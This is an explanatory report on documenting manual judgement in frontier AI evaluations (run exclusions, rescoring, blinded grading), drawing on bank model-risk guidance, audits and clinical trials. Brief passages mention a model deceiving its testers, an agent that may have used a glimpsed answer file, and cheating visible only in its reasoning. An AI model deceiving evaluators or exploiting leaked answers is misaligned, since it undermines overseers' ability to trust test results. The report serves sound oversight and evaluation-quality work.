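| Excluded or rescored runs | Only ambiguous questions | Disqualified successes and refusals | Faults, fixes and reruns | — |
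| Effect of exclusions on the score | — | Yes | — | — |
| Code | — | — | Version of the evaluation code | Formula or code for the metric |
| Who made each decision, and when (in none of the four) | — | — | — | — |
| Graders' labels before they conferred (in none of the four) | — | — | — | — |
| Time that graders spent (in none of the four) | — | — | — | — |

A team could follow all four texts and still leave a reviewer unable to tell who had excluded a run. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, already expects banks to document their manual processes as well as their automated ones.

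### Which texts are binding?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding text. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign undertake to follow it. As NAAIMES notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a score reflects the model's behaviour and not a fault in the test. External validity means the result also holds in real conditions, and reproducibility means someone else could repeat the evaluation and get much the same result.

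These requirements affect manual steps, because a developer could hardly show that its score was reproducible if nobody had recorded which runs the team dropped and under what rule. But this is an inference from a general requirement, and a signatory could argue that publishing its settings and code was enough.

The other texts are not binding. STREAM is a proposal, and a team can use *Evaluation Cards* without filling in every field. The guidance from NAAIMES and ISED and OpenAI's playbook are advice, although an evaluator who depends on OpenAI for access to its models may find the playbook hard to ignore. OpenAI already asks those who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run in its Codex software.

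The US guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is a voluntary draft. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report results. Much of the NAAIMES guide builds on it. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and NAAIMES was still citing the initial public version that July. One of the responses, Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that evaluators should measure a model's reliability as well as its accuracy, and urges NIST to widen the scope of the final version.

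STREAM's first version does not cover uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task when they have help from an AI model. NIST has since begun work on such studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November and invited public comment.

### A record for one excluded run

In the invented evaluation from the first section, an agent displayed every file in a folder, including one that contained the answer, and then worked through the task in its own way. Suppose the team decides to leave this run out. It has already counted the three runs with copied answers, the partly correct answers and the abortive runs as failures. Its record might look like this:

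| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Task 63, attempt 1, final set |
| Decision | Leave the run out of the score |
| Reason | The agent saw the answer before it solved the task, and the transcript does not show whether it used it |
| Evidence | Transcript, messages 14 to 31 |
| Rule applied | Rule 4, version 2 (4 May, before the final runs): leave out a run if the agent saw the answer and its use of it is unclear |
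| Decided by | R. Mensah, evaluator, who had not seen the total score |
| Second reader | L. Novak, who would have counted a pass because the agent's method differed from the one in the file |
| Date | 12 May 2026 |
| Effect on the score | 56 of 99 (56.6%) without the run; 57 of 100 (57.0%) if it passes; 56 of 100 (56.0%) if it fails |
| Effect on the conclusion | None: the time horizon is between 22 and 24 minutes in all three cases, and stays below the one-hour limit when doubled |
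| Next step | Remove the answer file, run the task again and report the new result separately |

The date of the rule may be the most valuable entry. If the team had written rule 4 on 12 May, a reviewer would have reason to ask whether someone designed it to remove an inconvenient result. Version control can confirm the date. The second reader's dissent is also worth keeping because it shows the case was close. If similar dissents appear in ten other records, the rule probably needs rewriting.

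The public report could be much shorter. One sentence could explain that the team left out one of 100 runs because the agent saw the answer, and that counting it as a pass would have raised the score by 0.4 percentage points. The report doesn't need to include names either, since STREAM allows developers to leave out details that could identify a grader, and a job title would be enough for most readers.

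When a script excludes many runs for the same reason, the team needs only one record for the rule, with a list of the affected runs. Someone should still read a few of those runs to check that the rule has not removed genuine failures.

### Objections to fuller records

The most obvious objection is that documentation takes time, and evaluators often work to tight release schedules. NAAIMES leaves open what a team with few resources should prioritise. But writing down a decision usually takes little time compared with making it. If each record took five minutes, METR could have documented all 27 runs that its monitor flagged for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a little over two hours. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough.

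The checks can take a lot of time. At eight minutes an answer, a second grader would need more than 13 hours to mark 100 answers. A team without that time can still report in a single line that one person graded everything, so that readers know to treat the score with care. ISED suggests that the amount of disclosure should depend on how risky the system is and how much harm it could do, and teams could use the same principle to decide which evaluations get a second grader.

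Security is a stronger objection in some fields. A rubric for questions about biological weapons may contain the correct steps, and a full description of a successful jailbreak could help others repeat it. Evaluators can sometimes black out the dangerous parts. In STREAM's sample question, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the gene and the steps of the protocol, but show how long the missing passages are and note that the question is about average in difficulty.

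If redaction isn't enough, a developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. The report can then still earn full credit under STREAM. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they give the developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked. The independent body's statement is useful only if the body saw enough to judge the work, so the statement should list what the developer showed it.

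A developer that withholds a dangerous rubric for security reasons can still publish the number of graders, their qualifications, their level of agreement (kappa) and the number of excluded runs. These details would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores meaningless. ISED says evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large share of the questions. It also suggests comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions, because a much higher score on the public ones would be evidence that the model had trained on them. Reed and colleagues argue that a single published example carries far less risk than a whole benchmark and still shows readers what the test is like. Records of exclusions can identify tasks by number, without revealing their content.

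The hardest objection to answer is that staff may fill in forms without thinking. *Evaluation Cards* raises other objections to checklists: they take a lot of mental effort, duplicate work between teams, leave information scattered and have rarely been widely adopted. It proposes collecting as much information as possible automatically from published sources, which also spares staff most of the form-filling. That works for settings and scores, but software can't recover the reason for an exclusion if nobody wrote it down.

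McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather than general ones about how a developer had built the test. They also had five people use a late draft to score two model reports, and clarified the wording in response. This should help, although a developer can still earn the point with a specific answer that reveals a poor process.

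Numbers that an outsider can recalculate are harder to report carelessly than general statements. "We reviewed all anomalous runs" could describe an afternoon's work or a quick glance. If a team reports that it excluded one run of 100 and gives the score with and without it, a reviewer with the logs can check the claim in minutes. If a developer will accept only a few extra lines in its model report, the most useful are probably the number of runs the team excluded or rescored, the rule it applied, and the highest and lowest scores that other reasonable decisions would have produced.

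## What do banks require of manual and judgement-based steps?

Bank supervisors wrote rules for spreadsheets, estimates and manual corrections because a wrong figure can cost a bank a lot of money. For example, a bank that undercounts its loans to one industry may keep lending to that industry when it should stop. The Basel Committee's principles on risk data cover how banks collect and add up such figures. US and UK supervisors have also issued guidance on bank models, the quantitative methods that turn data into estimates.

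A bank model may be a short statistical formula that predicts how many borrowers will fail to repay, so it isn't necessarily an AI model. A credit-scoring system that has learned from past loans is both a bank model and an AI model. A language model that drafts emails for a bank's staff is an AI model but not a bank model, because it doesn't produce an estimate.

### The Basel principles on risk data

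The Basel Committee's *Risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2019) applies to systemically important banks, whose failure could harm the wider financial system, and to any work they outsource. The Committee first published these principles in 2013, and they now form chapter SRP36 of its standards. It wants national supervisors to review banks' compliance periodically and to have the power to make banks fix any problems found.

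The Committee prefers automation for most processes, which reduces the risk of errors, but it accepts that people may have to step in where a process needs professional judgement. It defines a manual workaround broadly, as the use of "human-based processes and tools" to transfer, manipulate or alter data that the bank will add up or report. This includes both copying a column from one file to another and guessing a missing number.

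### One spreadsheet adjustment

Suppose a bank caps its lending to property developers at €8 billion. At the end of March, its systems report a total of €7.54 billion for the whole group except one subsidiary, whose data transfer has failed. An analyst finds in a spreadsheet that the subsidiary had lent €400 million at the end of February. She adds 10% because a manager there told her about some new loans. Her entry of €440 million brings the total to €7.98 billion, just inside the limit.

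The Basel Committee allows the analyst to substitute expert judgement for complete and accurate data only occasionally, and only if this does not materially affect the bank's compliance with the principles. A single failed transfer would fit this exception. If the transfer failed every month, the bank would be relying on her estimates routinely, which the exception does not allow, however carefully she made them.

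The spreadsheet needs controls of its own. Banks call tools that staff build themselves, outside the IT department, "end-user computing". The Committee expects a bank that relies on such tools to have policies for their use and to apply its controls consistently. It also expects controls on risk data to be as robust as those on accounting data. The Committee does not list particular controls for spreadsheets, but this bank could lock the formulas, save every version and have a colleague compare the entry with the manager's message, who would notice if the analyst had typed 44 instead of 440. Locked formulas don't help anyone judge whether 10% was a reasonable allowance.

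The bank has to document the process and criteria behind the judgement clearly enough for an independent reviewer to follow them. The note would have to give the February figure, what the manager said about the new loans, and why the analyst chose 10% rather than 5% or 20%. Writing only "analyst's estimate" would not be enough. The Committee asks for a record that makes independent review possible, but it does not ask for a second opinion on every estimate.

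The bank must also explain why the workaround is appropriate, how critical it is to the accuracy of the total, and how the bank proposes to reduce its impact. Here the bank can explain that the report is due the next morning and that a blank would understate its lending by about €400 million. To reduce the impact, it can repair the transfer and set an alarm for the next failure.

Criticality depends on more than an entry's size. This entry makes up only 5.5% of the total, but if the true figure is more than €20 million higher than the estimate, an error of less than 5%, the bank has broken its limit. When a bank leaves information out of a report, the Committee similarly asks whether the correct information would have changed the decision-makers' judgement, and tells banks to look beyond the size of the amount.

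A few days later the subsidiary's actual figure arrives, and it is €455 million. The bank now has to reconcile the two numbers by comparing them and explaining the difference. Perhaps the manager had not heard about one of the loans. The corrected total is €7.995 billion, only €5 million below the bank's limit. The Committee also expects banks to measure the accuracy of their data over time and to have a set procedure for reporting poor data to someone who can act on it. A list of the analyst's past estimates beside the actual figures would show whether she tends to guess low.

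Someone independent must validate the whole process of collecting and reporting risk data. The Committee notes that banks commonly use staff with expertise in IT, data and reporting for this, and it wants these staff to work separately from the internal auditors. Senior managers should understand how far the bank's totals depend on manual processes, and the board should know about limitations in the reports it receives. For example, if €440 million of a reported €7.98 billion is an estimate, board members should be able to see that.

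### The US guidance of 2011

Judgement enters a bank model less visibly, through the choice of data, assumptions and method. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (letter SR 11-7, 2011) set out how banks should control this judgement. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Their definition of a model explicitly included methods whose inputs were partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. Suppose loan officers rate the management of each company from 1 to 5, and a formula converts the ratings into a chance of default. The guidance would cover this method even though the ratings are opinions. The Federal Reserve added in a footnote that banks should also have a rigorous control process for approaches too qualitative to count as models.

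Validation, which meant checking that a model performed as expected, had three main parts. Reviewers examined the model's design, including whether its developers' judgement was well informed, carefully considered and consistent with published research and sound industry practice. They monitored the model in use to see whether new products or market conditions had made it unsuitable. They also compared its output with what happened, for instance by checking last year's predicted defaults against the actual ones. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

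The Federal Reserve generally expected banks to have each model validated by people who had not built or used it and had no stake in the outcome. It accepted that developers could do some of the validation most effectively themselves, but an independent party then had to review their work critically and carry out additional checks.

The guidance was built around what supervisors call "effective challenge", because independence alone does not make a reviewer useful. The 2011 letter describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and as dependent on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, lacks competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and lacks influence if managers can ignore their objections.

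The letter also covered adjustments to a model's output. A team with little faith in its data could, for example, raise a predicted default rate from 2% to 2.5%, but even a cautious adjustment like this had to be well supported. The bank could instead give the output less weight or use it only alongside other methods. In every case, the documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions.

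### The text that replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a shorter, looser text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people had found the old text too prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and examiners had long treated it as if it were legally binding.

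| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Expert judgement | Covered as an input if the output is a number; must be well informed and carefully considered | Validation includes assessing and documenting qualitative judgements, and comparison with real outcomes helps to test them |
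| Documentation | Enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with no stated test |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Simple spreadsheets | No express exclusion | Simple arithmetic is outside the definition of a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
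| Enforceability | Examiners treated it as binding, according to Davis Polk | No supervisory criticism for failing to follow it |

The new text keeps effective challenge almost unchanged and explicitly names independence. It weakens the rule on who validates models, and there is a fair argument for that change. A separate department can approve models without reading them closely, while a knowledgeable colleague who works near the developer may find real errors. But a supervisor can check on an organisation chart whether a reviewer reports to the developer, whereas checking whether a review was rigorous means redoing part of the work. The agencies did keep a warning about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

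The loss of the documentation test may matter more. In 2011 a bank could test its documentation by checking whether an outsider could understand the model from it. It is much harder for a reviewer to hold a bank to "adequate" documentation, although the Federal Reserve still describes validation as including a record of the main modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgements.

According to the new guidance, when a model's design relies substantially on judgement, a quantitative comparison with outcomes helps to evaluate how good that judgement was. For example, if experts estimate a default rate of 2% and 320 of 10,000 borrowers (3.2%) default, the estimate was too low, and the bank can ask whether the experts misjudged the borrowers or missed a coming recession. Banks learn the outcomes within a year or two, whereas evaluators judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened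 do not.

The analyst's spreadsheet falls outside the new definition because it only adds one figure to another. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, not spreadsheets as such, so a spreadsheet that uses a complex statistical method to estimate defaults could still count as a model. The agencies also dropped the phrase "techniques, and assumptions" from the 2011 definition. That phrase had made it easier to argue that a calculation with a guess in it was a model. Fixed-rule software is also excluded, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A short script that deletes incomplete records would therefore be excluded, even though the choice to delete them involves judgement.

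The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The Basel principles still apply to the analyst's entry if her bank is systemically important. At a smaller bank, neither text specifies what she must write down.

The agencies are more specific about how banks customise models that they buy. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the April letter, describes it as sound practice to document, justify and evaluate such adjustments as part of validation. If a bank needs a model before validation is finished, the guidance states that it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and decide on controls, such as limits on the model's use.

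The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies state that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or handles model risk so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. An examiner could therefore act if a bank had endangered itself by using a model nobody had checked. The OCC had begun to relax its position before 2026. In 2025 it told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

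### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and AI agents. The agencies left these out because both are new and changing quickly. An article in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. In the same April bulletin, the OCC said the three agencies would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future".

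As of 4 December 2026, the three agencies do not appear to have issued the request they had promised. The FDIC published a separate request late in the year. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request asks how the FDIC should examine banks' IT systems and mentions AI agents among the new threats.

Examiners have meanwhile been asking banks about AI without new rules. In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October the questions were more pointed. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that supervisors wanted to know whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, and whether people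 remained involved in the important ones.

The OCC then filled part of the gap alone, announcing a framework for its examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, documentation and independent challenge. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that it creates no new requirements. The OCC does not intend it as a compulsory self-assessment for banks.

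The framework starts from the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This fits poorly with the April definition of a model, which requires complexity and leaves out most rule-based software. The OCC's focus on consequences seems better for manual steps, since the analyst's sum was trivial but could still have hidden a broken limit.

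Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may ask whether the people overseeing an AI system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. These conditions are similar to those for effective challenge. Examiners may also consider a single validation insufficient if a system's output varies or its behaviour changes when a supplier updates it.

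The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and says in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote does not include the reviewer's role or a description of the edits, so by the standard of the 2011 guidance an outsider would learn little from it.

### UK rules on adjustments after a model has run

UK supervisors pay particular attention to changes people make to a model's output. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). They apply to UK banks and some other firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The definition of a model in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* keeps the older, wider wording, including "techniques, and assumptions", and uses "output" where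 the US agencies require quantitative estimates.

Suppose a bank's model predicts £50 million of mortgage losses using data from years of low interest rates. Rates have since risen, so staff use their judgement to add £10 million. This is a post-model adjustment, and it resembles an evaluator's decision to rescore a run after a program has scored it. According to KPMG's (2023) summary of the rules, a bank should have procedures for the independent review of such adjustments. A reviewer would probably ask why staff chose £10 million rather than £5 million or £20 million, whether the model already allowed for part of the same risk, and when the adjustment would end.

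The PRA softened its draft after consulting the industry. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) acknowledged that adjustments are an important tool for managing risk, and changed the principle on their use to allow for proportionality, so that a small adjustment need not get the same scrutiny as a large one. This was sensible, because staff would have a reason to leave a known error in place if supervisors treated every adjustment as an admission of failure. However, a bank could repeat the same £10 million adjustment every year and never repair the model, which is a good reason to record an end date.

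### Do banks comply, and do the controls work?

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, describes recent meetings with supervisors and the industry. It reports that banks still struggle with the principles on risk data that the Committee published thirteen years earlier. Banks have trouble tracing a figure from its origin to its final use, partly because they run old systems and hold data in many places. Some also find it hard to produce an accurate and complete report at short notice, particularly in a crisis.

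The Basel Committee says that balancing manual and automated processes takes a lot of resources when a bank's data are scattered, but helps banks add up their risks properly. At some banks, resistance to change, divided responsibilities and inattentive senior managers have slowed progress. The Committee suggests that banks practise producing unplanned reports in quiet times, and treat figures with more caution when they know the process behind them is weak.

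The newsletter is good evidence that these problems persist, but it does not include figures on how many banks comply or how many errors banks make. It summarises what people told the Committee, and a bank may have reasons to understate its difficulties to a supervisor. The principles are demanding, so slow progress could mean that banks neglected them or that the work is hard, and the newsletter gives some support to both explanations.

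The supervisors' texts give no data on whether the controls reduce errors. The US agencies based their 2026 revision on fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The supervisory experience deserves some weight, because examiners see the internal workings of many banks, but an outsider cannot test it.

A bank can better judge whether a control works by comparing its estimates with the figures that arrive later. If the analyst's bank kept both numbers for every missing transfer, it could see whether the estimates became more accurate after a second person began to review them. Counting errors before and after the control was introduced would not settle the question, because a bank that starts checking its spreadsheets properly will find more mistakes at first, even if its staff make no more than before.

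## How have practices from finance and other sectors been applied to AI evaluation?

Nobody appears to have applied the guidance on bank models to a safety evaluation of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Most existing work consists of proposals. Evaluators have adopted a few individual practices, mainly blind grading, but many other parallels with older industries remain untested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes the use of established risk management in frontier AI as comparatively limited.

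The closest attempt is *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), which applies the 2011 US guidance on model risk to generative AI that banks use themselves. It treats prompt wording as part of a model's specification, so reviewers have to examine the wording too. An evaluator could treat an AI grader's rubric the same way, though the paper does not cover tests of dangerous abilities.

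*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the discipline banks apply to their models is relevant wherever an institution delegates an important decision to a model and has to bear the consequences of its errors. The second condition fits AI developers poorly. A bank that underestimates its losses usually loses its own money first, but if a developer underrates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the victims suffer most of the harm. Developers therefore have less reason to look for their own mistakes, so independent checks probably matter more for them than for banks.

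The banking definitions also cover only some parts of an AI evaluation. METR's time horizon would probably count as a model under the 2026 US guidance, because it uses a statistical method to turn test results into a numerical estimate. An AI grader would fall outside the guidance because it is generative AI. A company that adopted the guidance as written could therefore validate the time horizon estimate without validating the grader that supplied the scores.

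The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. This idea seems useful for AI evaluation too. Many evaluators use the same few AI graders and the same software, so two teams' results could agree because both teams used the same faulty tool. Evaluators could record which results depend on which grader, much as banks keep lists of their models, and recheck every affected result when someone finds a mistake in a grader.

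### Three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how AI companies could adopt a scheme common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, who also manage its risks. The second line is the risk and legal staff who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to managers and check whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

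Suppose the company in the invented evaluation used this scheme. Its grader failed eight partly correct answers. Passing them would have raised the score from 56 to 64 out of 100 and the doubled time horizon from about 45 minutes to about 70, above the one-hour limit. The research lead would be responsible for the decision to fail them. A risk officer would ask whether the team had written its rule on partial credit before seeing the scores, and could have a second person mark the eight answers. An internal auditor would check whether the risk officer asks such questions whenever a result is close, and would tell the board if not, but would not normally mark the answers again.

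It is less clear where the evaluators belong. They produce results that someone else should challenge, but they also check the work of the researchers who trained the model. If the company counts them as risk staff, there may be nobody between them and internal audit to question their grades. Schuett advised companies against giving the second-line role to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

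A common criticism of the scheme is that risk staff may see only what the people they oversee choose to show them. In an evaluation, this would happen if the risk officer received a spreadsheet of scores but could not open the transcripts. Another criticism is that each group may assume another has caught an error. Schuett thought these were real weaknesses but not reasons to reject the scheme.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisation followed the three-lines scheme, although the figure excludes people who had not heard of it. A 2021 survey of 415 audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 88% of organisations overall and 96% of financial institutions used it. In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that large technology companies or AI research laboratories had adopted the scheme.

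He also found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perceptions may not reflect an actual decline. AI companies would therefore be copying a scheme that is popular but unproven.

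### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued for internal audit in more detail. When a company's chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment. In the hypothetical evaluation, the risk officer might report that the agent was below the limit, and the auditor could add that this result depended on eight answers that one person had marked.

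Schuett gave four reasons why a developer's own evaluations may mislead its board. The company may not test for a dangerous ability, a laboratory result may not carry over to real use, staff may play down a worrying result, and a model may deceive its testers. Manual judgement is most vulnerable to staff playing down results, because researchers often evaluate models they helped to build and have strong reasons to release them quickly. Schuett suggested that internal auditors sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that look biased.

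The Federal Reserve gives internal audit a similar role in banks. Auditors assess whether the checks on models are rigorous, generally without repeating them. An internal auditor with this role at an AI company would therefore be unlikely to notice one wrong grade, but could notice that the company never has a second person grade anything.

Schuett acknowledged that audits cause friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. In the 2024 version of his article, which relies on public information, he wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though some may have created one since.

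Anthropic had already set up a team to show how its methods for controlling its models could fail. This resembles the effective challenge that bank supervisors look for. But the team's job was to test safety methods, whereas an internal auditor would also examine how Anthropic reached its evaluation results and decisions.

### Levels of assurance from outside auditors

Internal auditors work for the developer, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own. They propose that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. Schuett (2022) argued that outside auditors may lack context, may not get the most sensitive information, and see a company only at intervals. He wanted both internal and external audits. That seems right for hand-graded results, because internal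 auditors can check transcripts at any time and outside auditors are freer to report poor grading publicly.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The table applies them to the eight partly correct answers as an illustration. The costs are the proposal's rough estimates, and the dates are its forecasts from January 2026.

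| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could do about the eight answers | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Run separate tests, but largely accept the company's account of its grading | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeat a sample of evaluations, read samples of the logs and interview the graders | Early to mid-2026 |
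| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Examine any grade and follow major decisions as people make them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also look for forged or hidden records | Possibly late 2027 |

For manual steps, the biggest improvement is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, the two lowest levels. An AAL-1 auditor could run good tests on the model and never learn that the company's own result depended on partial credit. AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect them to catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but not problems in evaluations they did not sample.

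To settle the dispute over the eight answers, the auditor would need the original answers and the rubric, and would have to grade the answers without seeing the company's grades. Repeating the evaluation would not settle it, because the agent would write new answers.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to record the reasoning behind key judgements, so that another auditor could follow the same approach and verify the result. Where possible, they want auditors to preregister their questions, measures and criteria. An audit is itself a judgement-based step, and they suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as an evaluation team would for its graders.

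Staff at organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the proposal, and such organisations could gain work from it. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's claims about demand and cost, but it does not weaken the argument that a developer should not be the only judge of its own grades.

### Blinded graders in clinical trials

Another proposal, Microsoft's 2025 white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, looks beyond finance and draws on eight case studies by outside experts to make recommendations for AI testing. For manual grading, some AI researchers already use a practice from medicine.

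In many large drug trials, a committee of specialists decides whether each suspected heart attack or stroke counts as one. The members do not treat the patients and do not know who received the drug. A written charter defines each kind of event and explains how to settle disagreements. A doctor who believes in the drug and knows who took it might dismiss an unclear scan from a treated patient but count a similar scan from an untreated patient as a heart attack. Blinded specialists still make mistakes, but those mistakes are less likely to favour one group.

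*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used similar precautions to compare two conversational AI systems. Psychiatrists who had not helped develop the systems graded transcripts labelled only with random codes. They did not know how either system had been trained, which one the researchers expected to do better, or that the transcripts came in matching pairs. This was a medical test, but a safety team could use the same procedure to compare two agents.

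*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) hid which company had made each system and fixed its statistical analysis in advance. A grader may still recognise a system from its style, even when the company is hidden. The study treated its comparison of answers with citations as secondary because the choice and style of citations might reveal the company. Someone who has read hundreds of agent transcripts could probably recognise some models by their style too.

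Removing clues about who or what wrote a text can damage the evidence. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), raters compared blinded versions of 30 AI notes and 30 doctors' notes with the originals. Blinding had added clinically significant information to one AI note and changed it in two others, but the raters found no such alterations in the doctors' notes. The difference could easily be chance, but any alteration is worrying in a safety test. Deleting a model's name from a transcript should be harmless, but paraphrasing its reasoning could remove the only sign that it cheated.

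*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, distinguishes endorsements from blinded measurements. A doctor who sees an AI grader's verdict and does not object gives an endorsement. Only a judgement made without seeing the verdict counts as a blinded measurement. By this standard, reviewers who use the Singapore government's tool give endorsements, because they see a suggested label first, while FAR.AI's second readers made measurements. The clinical study also discloses that its only human rater was one of its authors, which lets readers allow for that person's bias. The rater had designed the materials under test and knew the study's claims beforehand.

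Blinding was far from universal even in medical AI. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people graded language models. Only 41 (29%) explicitly reported blind grading, and another 20 (14%) used graders who knew the source of the answers. There appears to be no similar count for safety evaluations. Some evaluators have adopted blind grading, but the use of a standing committee with its own charter remains untested in AI evaluation.

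### Laboratory checks and audit files

US rules require laboratories that run animal safety studies for new drugs to have a quality-assurance unit that is independent of the people running the study. The unit checks that any departure from the approved plan was authorised and recorded, and compares the final report with the raw data. Anyone who corrects an entry must keep the original readable, sign and date the change, and give a reason.

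These rules make it harder for a scientist to leave out an animal with inconvenient results without disclosing it, or to publish a table that doesn't match the lab notebook. Quality-assurance staff can do much of the checking without being better scientists than the people they check. In an AI evaluation, they could confirm that an exclusion rule existed before the final runs and that the published score matches the log, but they could not determine whether an agent that glimpsed an answer had cheated.

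METR's 2024 guidelines gave an outside reviewer a similar job. But no AI developer or evaluator appears to have published an account of a permanent unit like those in drug laboratories, so it is unclear how well one would work.

In the United States, financial auditors must document their work so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to it can understand what they did, what evidence they found and what they concluded. The file must also show who did and reviewed each piece of work, and when. Auditors have to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion, which prevents them from editing the file to support only one answer.

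This would fill a gap in the guidance for AI evaluators, because none of the four texts compared earlier calls for a record of who made each decision, or when. The auditing proposal does call for the reasons behind judgements, but only for the outside auditor's work. Evaluators could apply the same test to their own work by giving a colleague from another team the file on one excluded run and asking them to explain the decision.

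### An excluded run under these rules

The next table applies the rules to task 63 in the invented evaluation, where the agent saw the answer file and Mensah and Novak disagreed about how to score the run. The mapping is only an illustration, and no evaluator is known to use all of these steps together.

| Step | Borrowed from | What it would mean for task 63 | Status in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
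| 1. Set the rule | Registered trial plans | The team writes its exclusion rule before the final runs | Proposed for audits |
| 2. Read the run | Clinical committees | Mensah and Novak read the transcript separately, without the model's name or total score | Some evaluators grade blind |
| 3. Settle the dispute | Clinical committees | A third person decides, under a procedure fixed in advance | Some evaluators use adjudicators |
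| 4. Change the score | Drug laboratories | The program's original pass stays visible beside the exclusion, with a name, date and reason | Untested parallel |
| 5. Check the report | Drug laboratories | Someone outside the team compares the published score with the log | Untested parallel |
| 6. Oversee the process | Three lines of defence | A risk officer asks whether the team treated similar runs alike, and an internal auditor checks that this happens | Proposed by Schuett |
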